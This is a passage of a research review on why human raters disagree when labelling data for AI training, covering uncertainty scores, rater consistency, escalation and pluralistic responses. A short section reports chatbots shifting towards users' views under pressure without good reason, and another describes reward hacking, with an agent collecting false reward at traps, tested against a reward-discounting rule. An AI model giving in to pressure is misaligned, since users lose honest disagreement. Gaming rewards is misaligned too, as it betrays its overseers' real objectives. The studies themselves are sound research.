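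Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tested both scores on photographs of facial expressions. Ten people had assigned each face to one of eight emotion categories. They trained an ensemble of five networks on the majority labels and split its entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. They expected the aleatoric score to follow human disagreement, and the epistemic score to rise when they corrupted the images with noise, blur and similar effects. For comparison, they trained a single network on the full distribution of votes.

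| Score | Rank correlation with human disagreement | Detection of corrupted images (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.657 | 0.587 |
| Epistemic | 0.586 | 0.599 |
| Single network trained on all votes | 0.671 | 0.526 |

The epistemic score followed disagreement almost as closely as the aleatoric score did, and the two scores were nearly tied at detecting corrupted images. Inoshita and Ueno defend the result as "conditional separation", meaning that each score follows its own target more closely than the other score does. They argue that this is enough for the scores to be useful, even if they aren't independent.

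Another of their results weakens that defence. They used the epistemic score to reject corrupted images while trying to keep clean images of ambiguous faces. When the threshold was set to reject 70% of the corrupted images, filtering by the epistemic score kept 18% of the ambiguous faces, compared with 10% when filtering by a single network's confidence. Rejecting 70% of all images at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. The epistemic score therefore tended to be higher for faces that people disagreed about than for images the network had not learned to handle. A developer who took a high score to mean ignorance would have discarded most of the ambiguous faces.

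Detecting corrupted images is also an imperfect test of ignorance. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on datasets with repeated human labels, which made it possible to estimate how much worse each prediction was than the best possible one. Ranking the methods by how well their epistemic scores identified this avoidable error gave a very different order from ranking them by how well they detected unfamiliar images, and some methods near the top of one ranking were near the bottom of another.

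Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, tested a variant of the credal design described earlier, in which the epistemic score is the variance between five small prediction networks. A separate output again learns the aleatoric score from human labels. The table compares its best correlation with human ambiguity with that of the best rival method:

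| Dataset | Best rival method | Trained on human ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.356 | 0.785 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.271 | 0.463 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.118 | 0.198 |

On CEBaB, removing the separate output reduced the correlation from 0.785 to 0.356 and barely changed the epistemic score. This is good evidence that learning directly from human labels improves an aleatoric score, and that variation between models is a poor substitute.

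The figure for restaurant reviews probably overstates how well the method detects disagreement. The target was the share of raters who answered "unknown" for a feature, and raters who all answer "unknown" agree with one another. The correlation was highest for noise level, where 75% of the labels were "unknown", presumably because most reviews don't mention noise. The score may therefore measure missing information, which is easier to find in a text than a difference of opinion. On GoEmotions, where the labels depend more on interpretation, the correlation was only about 0.2.

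The epistemic score correlated weakly with wrong predictions, at about 0.3 on the restaurant reviews and 0.1 on GoEmotions.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) also suggests that training on human labels helps a model's uncertainty track human disagreement. In image datasets with several raters, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.24 to 0.55 for a single model. It was higher for facial expressions, where the training labels came from majority votes, than for a dataset whose training labels were not produced that way.

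### What a fair test on preferences would need

No test on preference data appears to have checked both scores against known values from real people. The benchmark in *RewardUQ* can't measure disagreement, *Diffusion Reward Models* tests only the disagreement score, and the credal model for preference data had known values only in its artificial test.

The main obstacle is the number of votes. Fang and colleagues identified four datasets with several judgements per comparison, namely MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, and obtained about 8,000 to 40,000 usable comparisons from each. That is enough for training a model but not necessarily for testing one. When a comparison has only a few votes, chance makes the observed disagreement differ a lot from the true disagreement, so even a perfect score would look mediocre. If population shares are spread evenly between 0% and 100%,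 the highest correlation that a perfect disagreement score could reach is:

| Votes per comparison | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

Only the test comparisons need this many votes. A set of 1,000 comparisons with 100 independent raters each would take 100,000 votes, about two and a half times as many as MultiPref contains. Researchers could then calculate how divided people are over each comparison and how far the model's forecast is from the true share.

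They should compare each score with both of these quantities, because a score can follow the other score's target as well as its own, as the test on faces showed. They should judge the correlation between the scores against the correlation between the true values, which is not necessarily zero.

The test should also vary how much relevant training data the model gets. For example, researchers could train one reward model without any medical prompts and another with them. On medical comparisons, the second model should have a lower epistemic score than the first, but about the same aleatoric score if the first could already estimate how divided people are. As in Lail's comparison, the epistemic score should also have to beat a simple vote count, in this case the number of votes available for similar prompts. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* recommends relying on scores only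 after checking them against several human labels per item.

Even a score that passed would measure disagreement without showing how much of it comes from values. To find that out, researchers would need the richer records described earlier and some prompts for which they know what the user meant.

For now, a high aleatoric score from a model trained on individual votes is reasonable evidence that people will give different answers, if someone has checked the score against new votes on similar prompts. Calling it a "values" score goes beyond the evidence, because misread prompts and shared mistakes can also raise it.

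The evidence that an epistemic score measures ignorance is weaker. The score may be high because people disagree, as it often was for faces, or low because every model in the ensemble lacks the same information. Without a direct check, an ensemble's score shows only how much models trained in a particular way differ.

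## Do people keep their answers when asked again or after discussion?

If raters who disagree give the same answers again weeks later, careless clicking can't explain much of their disagreement, and lasting differences between people are the more likely cause. If they often change their answers, much of the disagreement may be noise. The formula for persistent disagreement quantifies this by comparing how often two raters differ with how often one rater differs from their own earlier answer.

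### Choosing between the same patients again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. People saw eight facts about each patient, such as the number of dependents, the years of life a transplant would add, and any past violent crimes. They could take part in up to five sessions of 60 choices, about two days apart on average. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a different order each time to make the repeated choices harder to recognise.

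In the two easiest of these six choices, one patient was ahead on seven of the eight facts. In the other four, each patient was ahead on the same number of facts, either two or four. Keswani and colleagues analysed 404 people who had valid answers from at least three sessions, after excluding sessions with a failed attention check. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the advantages were evenly divided.

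An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), had fewer participants but more repeats. It ran for up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. People departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time when nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and 10–18% of the time when the choice was controversial.

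In one controversial choice, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The votes split 53 to 47, and people gave their usual answer 86% of the time.

The formula for persistent disagreement needs a slightly different figure, the chance that two answers from the same person differ. Someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time will give two different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report for their larger experiment give these rough estimates:

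| Vote on the controversial choice | Two people differ | One person's two answers differ | Share of the variation that is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–47 | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 63–37 | 47% | 21% | 55% |
| 72–28 | 40% | 18% | 55% |

A little over half of the variation comes from stable differences between people, and the rest comes from people changing their answers. This is good evidence that people differ in how they make these choices. But a developer who asked each person only once and treated every difference as a difference in values would overestimate the stable part by more than two-thirds.

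### What a changed answer can mean

Accidental choices explain little of the change. In the larger experiment, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to correct it less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain the change well either, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. In the choice that split 53 to 47, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones. Keswani and colleagues also found that answers were somewhat less stable among people who took longer, and among those who weighed more facts.

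Both studies fitted a set of weights to each person's choices and found that people changed their answers more often when these weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. Random error would have this effect, and Boerstler and colleagues point out that indifference would too. Some people may also alternate on purpose.

People may also change their minds and stay changed. Suppose someone chooses patient A in the first three sessions and patient B in the last two. Their usual answer is A, which they gave 60% of the time, so they get the same stability score as someone who picks A at random at that rate, though only the first person has settled on a new view. The order of the answers would help distinguish them. After a lasting change, the two answers within a session should still match, while random answers would often differ. The kidney studies' data allow this check, but the stability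 score pools all the answers.

Keswani and colleagues looked for lasting change by fitting a separate decision rule to each person's answers in each session. They measured how often the rules from two sessions predicted the same choice. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

In a similar analysis, Boerstler and colleagues found that rules fitted to the same person's answers on different days agreed on about 80% of all possible choices, only slightly more than the 73–75% for rules fitted to different people. But 60 answers are too few to fit a rule precisely. Even when the researchers generated answers from one perfectly consistent rule, the fitted rules agreed only about 88% of the time. Someone with fixed values who made occasional errors would score below 88%, so the drop to 80% doesn't prove that anyone's values changed.

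The 2025 study divided people into four groups, according to whether their answers and their fitted rules were more or less stable than the median:

| Answers | Fitted rule | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Few facts mattered, and the most important one gained weight |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Also came to rely more on the most important fact, but began by using more facts |
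| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Many facts mattered, with similar weights throughout |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Many facts mattered, and their weights changed a lot |

The people in the first two groups may have narrowed their attention because they were tired, in which case their early answers are a better guide to their values. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

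Some consistent answers may come from a shortcut rather than careful thought. People who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. These ratings matched the fitted rules least well in the two groups with more stable answers, whose members said they had considered more facts than they appeared to use. The difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance.

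Unstable answers also made people harder to predict. For models trained on one person's choices, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable, because if someone departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, no model can predict their answer correctly more than 80% of the time.

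The increase in errors over time is better evidence of real change. In three of four tests, models for the least stable group became less accurate as people made more choices after the session used for training. If the answers had been purely random, the error rate would have stayed level, so some people probably changed how they decided, at least for several days.

### Labelling the same text twice

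Language researchers rarely check whether raters give the same answers when asked again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported such a check, more than half of them about machine translation. Most of the checks took place in the same session as the first labelling, when raters may remember their earlier answers.

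Abercrombie and colleagues therefore waited two weeks before asking raters to label the same texts again. Sixteen people completed both rounds of four tasks, with 50 texts in each. The researchers had chosen texts on which earlier raters disagreed. The last column below applies the same calculation as for the kidney choices:

| Task | Two raters differ | One rater's two answers differ | Share of the variation that is stable |
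|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 19% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 34% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 18% |

Most of the variation here comes from raters who contradict themselves, which fits the error view much better than the kidney results do. With only 16 raters, the shares are uncertain, and inattention could explain some of the changed answers. The kidney studies excluded sessions with failed attention checks and gave people a short list of clear facts, whereas labelling a text also requires interpreting it, and a rater may interpret it differently the second time.

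The task of judging whether one sentence follows from another had the largest stable share. This also went against a common assumption about which tasks involve personal values. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected raters to be more consistent about offensiveness and sentiment, which people usually consider subjective, than about the two linguistic tasks.

They also hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to classify individual texts. A text would count as subjective if raters disagreed with each other but repeated their own answers, and as ambiguous or difficult if they also contradicted themselves. To test this, two trained researchers sorted the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their categories had no significant relationship with the raters' consistency. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), so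 the test may have failed because the categories were unreliable.

A single round of labels can make raters look more certain than they are. In the dataset behind *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters could choose several labels for a pair of sentences, but they chose just one 83% of the time. The study concludes that much of the variation comes from differences between people rather than from each person's uncertainty. But a rater can be sure of an answer and still give a different one, with equal certainty, when asked again.

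When people are asked again, some kinds of answers can change more than others. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) analysed how one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries between segments were fairly stable (kappa of 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were much less so (0.17 to 0.29). Unfamiliarity with the labels can't be the reason, because the expert had designed them.

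In two of the myths, the expert began the same role one step earlier or later than before about twice as often as chance would predict. This suggests that the expert saw the same sequence of events but placed the turning points differently, rather than labelling at random. Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it, and the data come from one person, so it may not hold for others.

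None of these studies asked people to compare chatbot answers, so their results may not apply to that task. But how a developer should interpret a split vote depends heavily on how often raters change their answers. Suppose two raters differ on 40% of comparisons between chatbot answers. If a rater who is asked again gives a different answer 20% of the time, as in the kidney choices, half of the disagreement is stable. If the rate is 26%, as in the language tasks, about a third is stable. If the two raters differ on only 27% of comparisons and the rate is 26%, almost none of the disagreement is stable.

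### What a stable difference can mean

As the Sieve of Eratosthenes example showed, a stable difference can come from what raters know and not from what they want. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow methods from survey research and psychology to divide the variation in labels by source:

- **The item.** Some texts are hard or ambiguous for everyone.
- **The rater.** Some people are stricter, more careful or better informed across all texts.
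- **The rater and the item together.** A person may have a lasting interpretation of a particular text that others don't share.
- **The moment.** The same person may answer differently when tired or distracted.

Separating all four requires several raters who label the same items more than once.

Chew and colleagues applied a version of this to the raters' reviews of one another's reasons in VARIERR NLI. If the reviews varied mostly because of the texts, that would suggest one shared truth that is sometimes hard to see. If they varied mostly because of stable differences between raters, or because particular pairs regularly accepted or rejected each other's reasons, that would suggest several coherent points of view.

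About 49% of the variation that the model assigned to a source came from how strict the reviewer was, 40% from the text, 10% from the pairing of reviewer and author, and 1% from the author alone. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual points of view describe the data better than a single truth does.

That conclusion seems too strong. The largest share reflects strictness, and a strict reviewer may understand a text the same way a lenient one does. The pairings are the best sign of shared interpretations, but their share is small, and part of it may come from raters favouring their own reasons, which some of them reviewed. With four raters, one unusual person can also change the estimates a lot.

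Another of their results counts more clearly against the error view. The odds that raters rejected their own reasons were about a third lower on ambiguous texts than on other texts. If raters disagreed mainly because of mistakes, they should have rejected their reasons more often on ambiguous texts. However, the measure of ambiguity came from the raters' own labelling patterns, so it is not fully independent of their rejections.

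Chew and colleagues warn that stable patterns in raters' answers don't prove that several answers are valid. Two raters may agree regularly because they share a bad habit, such as judging that one sentence follows from another whenever the two have many words in common. Specialists may also form one group and novices another.

Raters' explanations can help show why they disagree. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted explanations in two datasets by type of reasoning and found that individual raters clearly preferred certain types. One rater relied on background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others who labelled the same items did so in 16% and 20%. Such habits could produce stable disagreement without any difference in values.

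Raters also sometimes gave the same type of reason for different labels. For instance, two raters might both note that the first sentence doesn't mention something in the second, but one concludes that the second sentence may or may not be true, and the other that the sentences contradict each other. They understand the text alike but apply the labels differently. In one of the datasets, the types of reason overlapped almost as much when four raters split evenly (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) as when all four agreed (0.62). In the other, the overlap was clearly lower for even splits (0.56 against 0.76). Clearer instructions might remove some stable disagreements of this kind.

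Differences between people may also show up only on certain texts. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, studied ratings of harmful language. In two datasets, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, no characteristic of the raters, such as age or gender, had a clear effect on its own once the analysis allowed for each person's general strictness. But in the offensiveness data, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. The patterns differed considerably between datasets. A developer who looked only at average ratings by age would miss this effect. Even a developer who found it would not know whether older raters objected more to the words or understood them differently.

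### After a discussion

Discussion is another test. Someone who disagrees because they missed a detail should change their answer once it is pointed out, but people who want different things may stay as far apart as before, even after a clear explanation.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, put online workers who disagreed into small groups. The two tasks were to decide whether a product review was sarcastic and whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The second task came with written definitions. Workers labelled the texts alone, explained their answers in a group chat, and then submitted final answers without seeing each other's. They could also choose "irresolvable". The analysis covered 308 groups: 206 began with two people against one, and 102 with one against one.

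Groups were less likely to agree when more members attributed the dispute to personal taste, unclear definitions or contradictory evidence in the text. This is consistent with discussion correcting errors but leaving other differences in place. However, the workers named these causes after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because their group had failed to agree.

The type of task made no significant difference to whether groups agreed, although workers said that the written definitions had helped them settle disputes about places and that the lack of a definition had made sarcasm harder.

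Agreement can also come from pressure. Schaekermann and colleagues took precautions against this, including false names, private final answers and the "irresolvable" option. But they also offered each worker 50 cents for every case the whole group answered correctly, compared with one dollar for a full stage of the work. Workers who doubted their own answers therefore had a reason to go along with the others.

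The evidence on whether people yield to pressure is mixed. The odds of agreement were about half as high in groups split two against one as in groups split one against one. If people mainly gave in to majorities, the odds should have been higher in the two-against-one groups, because the lone dissenter faced more opponents. But each one-against-one group had lost a third member, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

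Groups also agreed less often when everyone wrote about the same amount. When one person writes most of the messages, that person may be explaining something the others missed, or the others may have stopped arguing. In their comments, some workers said that group members had pointed out overlooked words or false assumptions, while others complained of one-word replies.

Schaekermann and colleagues added two small comparison groups to find out what makes people change their answers. In one, 24 people reconsidered their labels without learning how others had voted. In the other, 26 people saw the votes but had no discussion. The researchers conclude that discussion can make answers more accurate and that exchanging arguments is an important part of this. This supports the view that people change their answers because of reasons rather than pressure when there is a correct answer. It is weaker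 evidence about matters of taste, where nobody can check whether the group moved in the right direction.

The workers gave their final answers within hours of their first ones. Asking them again in private a few weeks later would be a useful test. Someone who had changed their answer after noticing a detail they had missed would probably keep the new answer, while someone who had only given in might return to the old one.

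## Does the cause change what a system should do?

Many researchers want to know why a vote split because they think each cause has its own remedy:

| Cause of the split | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model has seen too few votes | Collect more votes | A new kind of medical prompt |
| Raters lack some knowledge | Consult an expert | The Sieve of Eratosthenes offered for the wrong problem |
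| The request is unclear | Ask the user | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" |
| People want different things | Give a pluralistic response | A long or a short answer about necklaces |
| A person cannot rank the options | Abstain and leave the choice to that person | A career in law or in music |

A pluralistic response presents several reasonable views, adapts to the user's view, or reflects the spread of views in a population. Saravanan and colleagues' rule (denoise, personalise or query) and the credal model's rule for choosing between adding raters and preserving disagreement each cover part of this table.

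A remedy that doesn't match the cause can be useless. Collecting more votes won't clarify a particular user's request, and an expert such as a jeweller can't say how long an answer that user would like.

Some of the right remedies are hard to apply. Developers who tune a chatbot with an AI judge may discourage it from asking questions, since the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested marked such questions down. A system also can't always abstain. A chatbot can describe both careers to Ann without recommending one, but a content moderator has to either keep a comment or remove it.

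### What one more vote is worth

The value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best choice with it, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. A developer should buy another vote if its value is higher than its price.

Suppose 1,000 users will send the necklace prompt, and each gains 1 cent from getting an answer they like. The developer can pick one answer for everybody now, or first buy one more vote for 50 cents. The system could also ask each user which answer they want, which always gives the right result but takes 0.4 cents' worth of the user's time.

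Here are the expected gains, after costs, in three situations where the forecast for the next forced vote is 50%:

| Situation | Pick now | Buy one vote, then pick | Ask every user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% prefer one answer, but the developer doesn't know which | $5.00 | **$6.30** | $6.00 |
| The developer knows that users are evenly divided | $5.00 | $4.50 | **$6.00** |
| Everyone likes both answers equally | **$10.00** | $9.50 | $6.00 |

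In the first situation, a single vote matches the majority's answer 80% of the time. The expected share of users who get the answer they prefer rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. That gain is worth $1.80, and the vote costs 50 cents. In the other two situations, the vote can't improve the choice, so the developer loses the 50 cents.

Even in the first situation, a second vote adds nothing on its own. If it agrees with the first, the developer's choice stays the same, and if it disagrees, the developer has to guess. It helps only if the developer will buy a third vote to break a tie. The first two votes disagree 32% of the time, so the average gain from this plan is 0.32 × $1.80, or 58 cents, which is less than the average cost of 66 cents. With 10,000 users, the average gain would be $5.76, well above the cost.

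So the best action differs in all three cases, even though the forecast is the same. But the calculation assumes the developer knows which case applies.

### Experts and authorities

Developers often plan to send difficult cases to a person, which is called escalation. Whom they should send them to depends on the cause.

The right person to ask about a question of fact is an expert. One mathematician can prove that the Sieve of Eratosthenes doesn't find generators, and others can check the proof. The raters who preferred the answer saying it does would probably change their minds if they understood the proof.

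An expert can't settle a dispute about values in this way. Suppose all reviewers understand a harsh comment about a religious group in the same way, but 60% would keep it and 40% would remove it. If the system sends each such comment to whoever is on duty, it will treat two identical comments differently 48% of the time. Each decision only adds one more vote to a split the developer already knew about.

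A value dispute needs someone with the authority to settle it. The user can decide how long an answer should be. For comments on a platform, the decision may belong to the team responsible for the platform's rules or, where the law applies, to a legislature or court. They have authority because of their role and because they are accountable for the decision, and their judgement may be no better than the reviewer's. They can also set one rule for all similar comments, so that the outcome no longer depends on which reviewer is on duty.

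### Forms of pluralistic response

Taylor Sorensen and others distinguished three forms of pluralism in 2024, which Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, summarise. A question such as whether it is wrong to eat meat could get any of them:

- **Overton.** The chatbot sets out the main reasonable views and the arguments for each. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate.)
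- **Steerable.** The chatbot answers from a particular point of view, for example when a user asks what a Buddhist vegetarian would say.
- **Distributional.** The chatbot's answers match the views of a population. If 30% of people think eating meat is wrong, about 30% of its answers say so.

The distributional form suits a simulated opinion survey. It seems a poor way to advise one person, who would get a single view at random and might not realise that others exist.

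To adapt to a person, a system needs a description of what that person values. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a rater's past judgements and write a short "value profile" to explain them. A profile might describe the rater as having a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model then used the profile to predict the same rater's other judgements.

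They compared how much the profile reduced prediction error with how much the past judgements themselves reduced it. For instance, if the judgements cut the error from 1.00 to 0.80 and the profile cut it to 0.85, the profile kept 75% of the useful information. The best profiles kept over 70% on each of four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements. Profiles were also more informative than demographic facts in four of the five datasets that had both. The exception was the political survey, where knowing a person's ideology helped a lot.

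A few shared profiles sometimes worked almost as well as individual ones. For toxic language, sorting raters into two groups kept 60% of the useful information. One group's profile described high tolerance and the other's sensitivity to harm. The groups may differ partly in strictness, so a "value" profile can also reflect how a rater uses the scale.

The evidence is weaker for chatbot preferences because the only dataset of that kind had about 8,000 ratings, too few for firm conclusions. In the moral-judgement dataset, the "raters" were values, rights and duties instead of people. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that different values could explain the same judgements, and that people may not want a system to infer their values. An advantage of a written profile is that the person it describes can read and correct it.

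A chatbot that adapts to each user by agreeing with them can also hide disagreement. Its answers will look diverse across all users, but no user will meet an opposing view. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this with two-step conversations in which the user asked for advice while expressing a debatable opinion, then insisted on that opinion without giving a new reason. Three outside coders judged the replies.

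| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73% | 81% |
| Changed for a good reason, as a share of all changes | 18% | 11% |
| Gave in to pressure, as a share of all changes | 49% | 62% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the limits of its view in 25% of its first replies, but in only 12% of its replies after the user insisted. Both models held firm more often on claims that someone could check, and gave way more often on personal and professional matters.

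The low share of changes for good reasons is partly due to the design, since the user never offered a good reason. The coders also counted unclear cases as giving in, as instructed. If a decision affects only the user, accepting it may be a way of respecting their choice. Still, the fall from 25% to 12% suggests that one balanced reply is not enough evidence that a chatbot will keep disagreement visible. Both models are now fairly old, so current ones may do better or worse.

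### Using reasons to decide when to escalate

A system has to recognise a value dispute before it can send it to the right person. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) proposes asking several AI moderators for a verdict and a written reason, then comparing both. If the moderators describe a comment similarly but reach different verdicts, they may be weighing the same considerations differently, so the system escalates the case to a person. If their descriptions also differ, they may not have understood the comment, so the system looks for more context first.

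*Knowing When to Escalate*, also by Wawer and Chudziak (2026), reports a larger experiment. They prompted one small language model, GPT-5.4-Nano, to act as five moderators, each with a different focus: preventing harm, understanding context, applying community norms, protecting free expression or following the law. Each moderator independently decided whether to keep or remove 1,000 items from Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset that preserves individual raters' judgements.

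Another model converted each reason into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers averaged the similarity of all ten pairs of reasons and called the reasons similar if the average was at least 0.72. Verdicts counted as agreeing if at least four of the five moderators gave the same one. The last column below shows how much human raters disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reasons | Verdicts | Proposed action | Items | Average human disagreement |
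|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | Decide, and keep the different explanations | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Agree | Decide automatically | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | Look for more context | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | Escalate to a person | 127 | 0.81 |

The researchers then tested how well this sorting identified the quarter of items on which people disagreed most. They compared it with six other methods:

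| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One moderator's stated confidence | 0.61 |
| Agreement among ten answers from one moderator | 0.64 |
| Entropy of the five verdicts | 0.66 |
| Variety of meanings in ten answers | 0.67 |
| Difference between the five reasons | 0.68 |
| Reasons and verdicts combined | 0.72 |
| Classifier trained on 200 items with known human disagreement | 0.73 |

The combined method did nearly as well as the trained classifier, though at the chosen thresholds its F1 score was higher (0.59 against 0.56). F1 is high when a method finds most of the contested items and flags few others. The combined method also beat the plain difference between reasons when the researchers replaced GPT-5.4-Nano with Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3. The advantage disappeared when all five moderators had the same prompt, so it depended on giving them different priorities. The method still needed some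 human data, because the researchers used 200 other items to choose the similarity threshold.

This is fair evidence that reasons help predict where people will disagree, but it doesn't show why. The test only measured whether human ratings varied, and they can vary because of values, missing context, careless raters or an unclear comment. A method that flagged only confusing comments could also score well.

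One of Wawer and Chudziak's examples has this problem. The comment says an unnamed group has lost touch with reality and is destroying what "we" built. The moderators concerned with harm and community norms wanted to remove it, while those concerned with free expression and the law wanted to keep it. Both sides cited the same features, which fits a conflict of values. But nobody could tell who the group was, and knowing might have settled the disagreement. The researchers accept that the method can't show whether a conflict of values or missing information caused the disagreement, and that a model may write its reasons to justify a verdict it has already reached.

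The prompts also make the moderators disagree by design. With five moderators and two verdicts, a split here means three against two. The moderators split on 76% of the items, compared with the 63% expected if each had tossed a coin. The two groups with split verdicts had similar levels of human disagreement, 0.73 and 0.81, although the rules call for different actions for them. To justify those actions, researchers would need comments for which they know whether context or values caused the dispute.

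The rule for automatic decisions also looks doubtful. It treats items as easiest when moderators give similar reasons and reach the same verdict, but people disagreed more about those items than about the ones where moderators agreed for different reasons. The group has only 41 items, so this could be chance.

Reviewers' time is another limit. In a smaller test of 600 items in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak's sorting method caught 85% of the most contested third, but only 40% of the items it flagged belonged to that third. This means it flagged about 70% of all items.

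### The case for one cautious rule

If systems can't reliably tell causes apart, a developer might do better to treat all uncertainty with the same caution. Some misdiagnoses do real damage:

| True cause | The system's diagnosis | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Value disagreement | The chatbot presents two sides of a question on which nearly everyone agrees |
| Value disagreement | Too little data | The developer pays for votes that keep splitting |
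| Value disagreement | Rater error | The minority's wishes disappear from the training data |
| Rater error | Value disagreement | Some users get a wrong answer because it seems to suit them |

The necklace example shows how accurate a diagnosis has to be. Suppose the hidden majority and the known even split are equally common, and the developer has to guess which one applies. Asking every user earns $6.00 in both cases. Buying a vote earns $6.30 if there is a hidden majority but $4.50 if users are evenly divided. The developer could buy a vote after guessing a hidden majority and ask everyone otherwise. If the guess is equally reliable in both cases, this earns more on average than always asking everyone only when the guess is right more than 83% of the time.

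A score with an AUROC of 0.72 would not be good enough. If its values follow bell curves of equal width in the two cases, the score identifies the correct case only about 66% of the time. The developer could buy votes only when the score is extreme, but this would earn less than a cent more per 1,000 users than always asking.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* applies a cautious rule to training. It reduces the value of any action whose reward is uncertain, whatever the source of the uncertainty. With the settings in the reward-discounting work, the rule is

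score = expected value / (1 + spread between models + spread between raters)

An action with an expected value of 12 and a total spread of 1 scores 6, so it ranks below an action whose value is certain to be 7. This is true whether the spread comes from the models or the raters.

The main test used a small grid in which a software agent earned 10 points for reaching a goal. The agent could also repeatedly collect 4 points at a trap, where the visible reward was high but visits were harmful under the true objective. Three simulated raters supplied noisy rewards.

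| Version of the agent | Trap visits per episode |
|---|---|
| No discount | 16.2 |
| Measures both uncertainties but doesn't act on them | 13.5 |
| Discount for rater disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount for model uncertainty only | 4 |
| Discount for both | About 0 |

So one rule worked without diagnosing the cause, and it worked best when it used both sources. But the test made this easy because one simulated rater was five times as erratic at the trap as elsewhere, so disagreement marked the place the agent needed to avoid. Disagreement doesn't mark bad options as clearly in real disputes about values.

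The results also leave unclear whether the cautious agent completed its task. Its average true return was −4.0, exactly what it would get by using all 40 steps without reaching the goal, at a penalty of 0.1 per step. But its visible return of 9.1 suggests that it did reach the goal. On a larger grid, it visited traps 93.6% less often than a standard agent, but its average visible reward fell from 166 to 1.2. That drop was partly intended, because much of the lost reward was false.

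The discount can be unfair when applied to people's values. Suppose raters could report their gains and losses in the earlier Pell Grant example, where mentioning the grant helps a minority of students a lot. The average gain is 3.2 units and the spread is 8.4, so the answer that mentions the grant scores 3.2 / (1 + 8.4) = 0.34. It loses to a bland answer that gives everybody half a unit and scores 0.5. The students' greater need increases the spread, which lowers the score as if the answer were less trustworthy.

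Caution also has ordinary drawbacks. A system that always asks would waste the time of users who like both necklace answers equally, at a cost of $4.00 per 1,000 users. A system that escalates every doubtful case would soon overwhelm its reviewers.

The two approaches can be combined by choosing between them according to the stakes. In Wawer and Chudziak's rules, the type of disagreement sets only the default action. If the risk is high or there is a legal duty, a person reviews the case whatever the moderators' reasons were. If the risk is low and review is expensive, the system decides and explains its decision. This seems sensible while diagnoses are unreliable, because the system then relies on them only where a mistake does least harm.

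### Which disagreements deserve preserving

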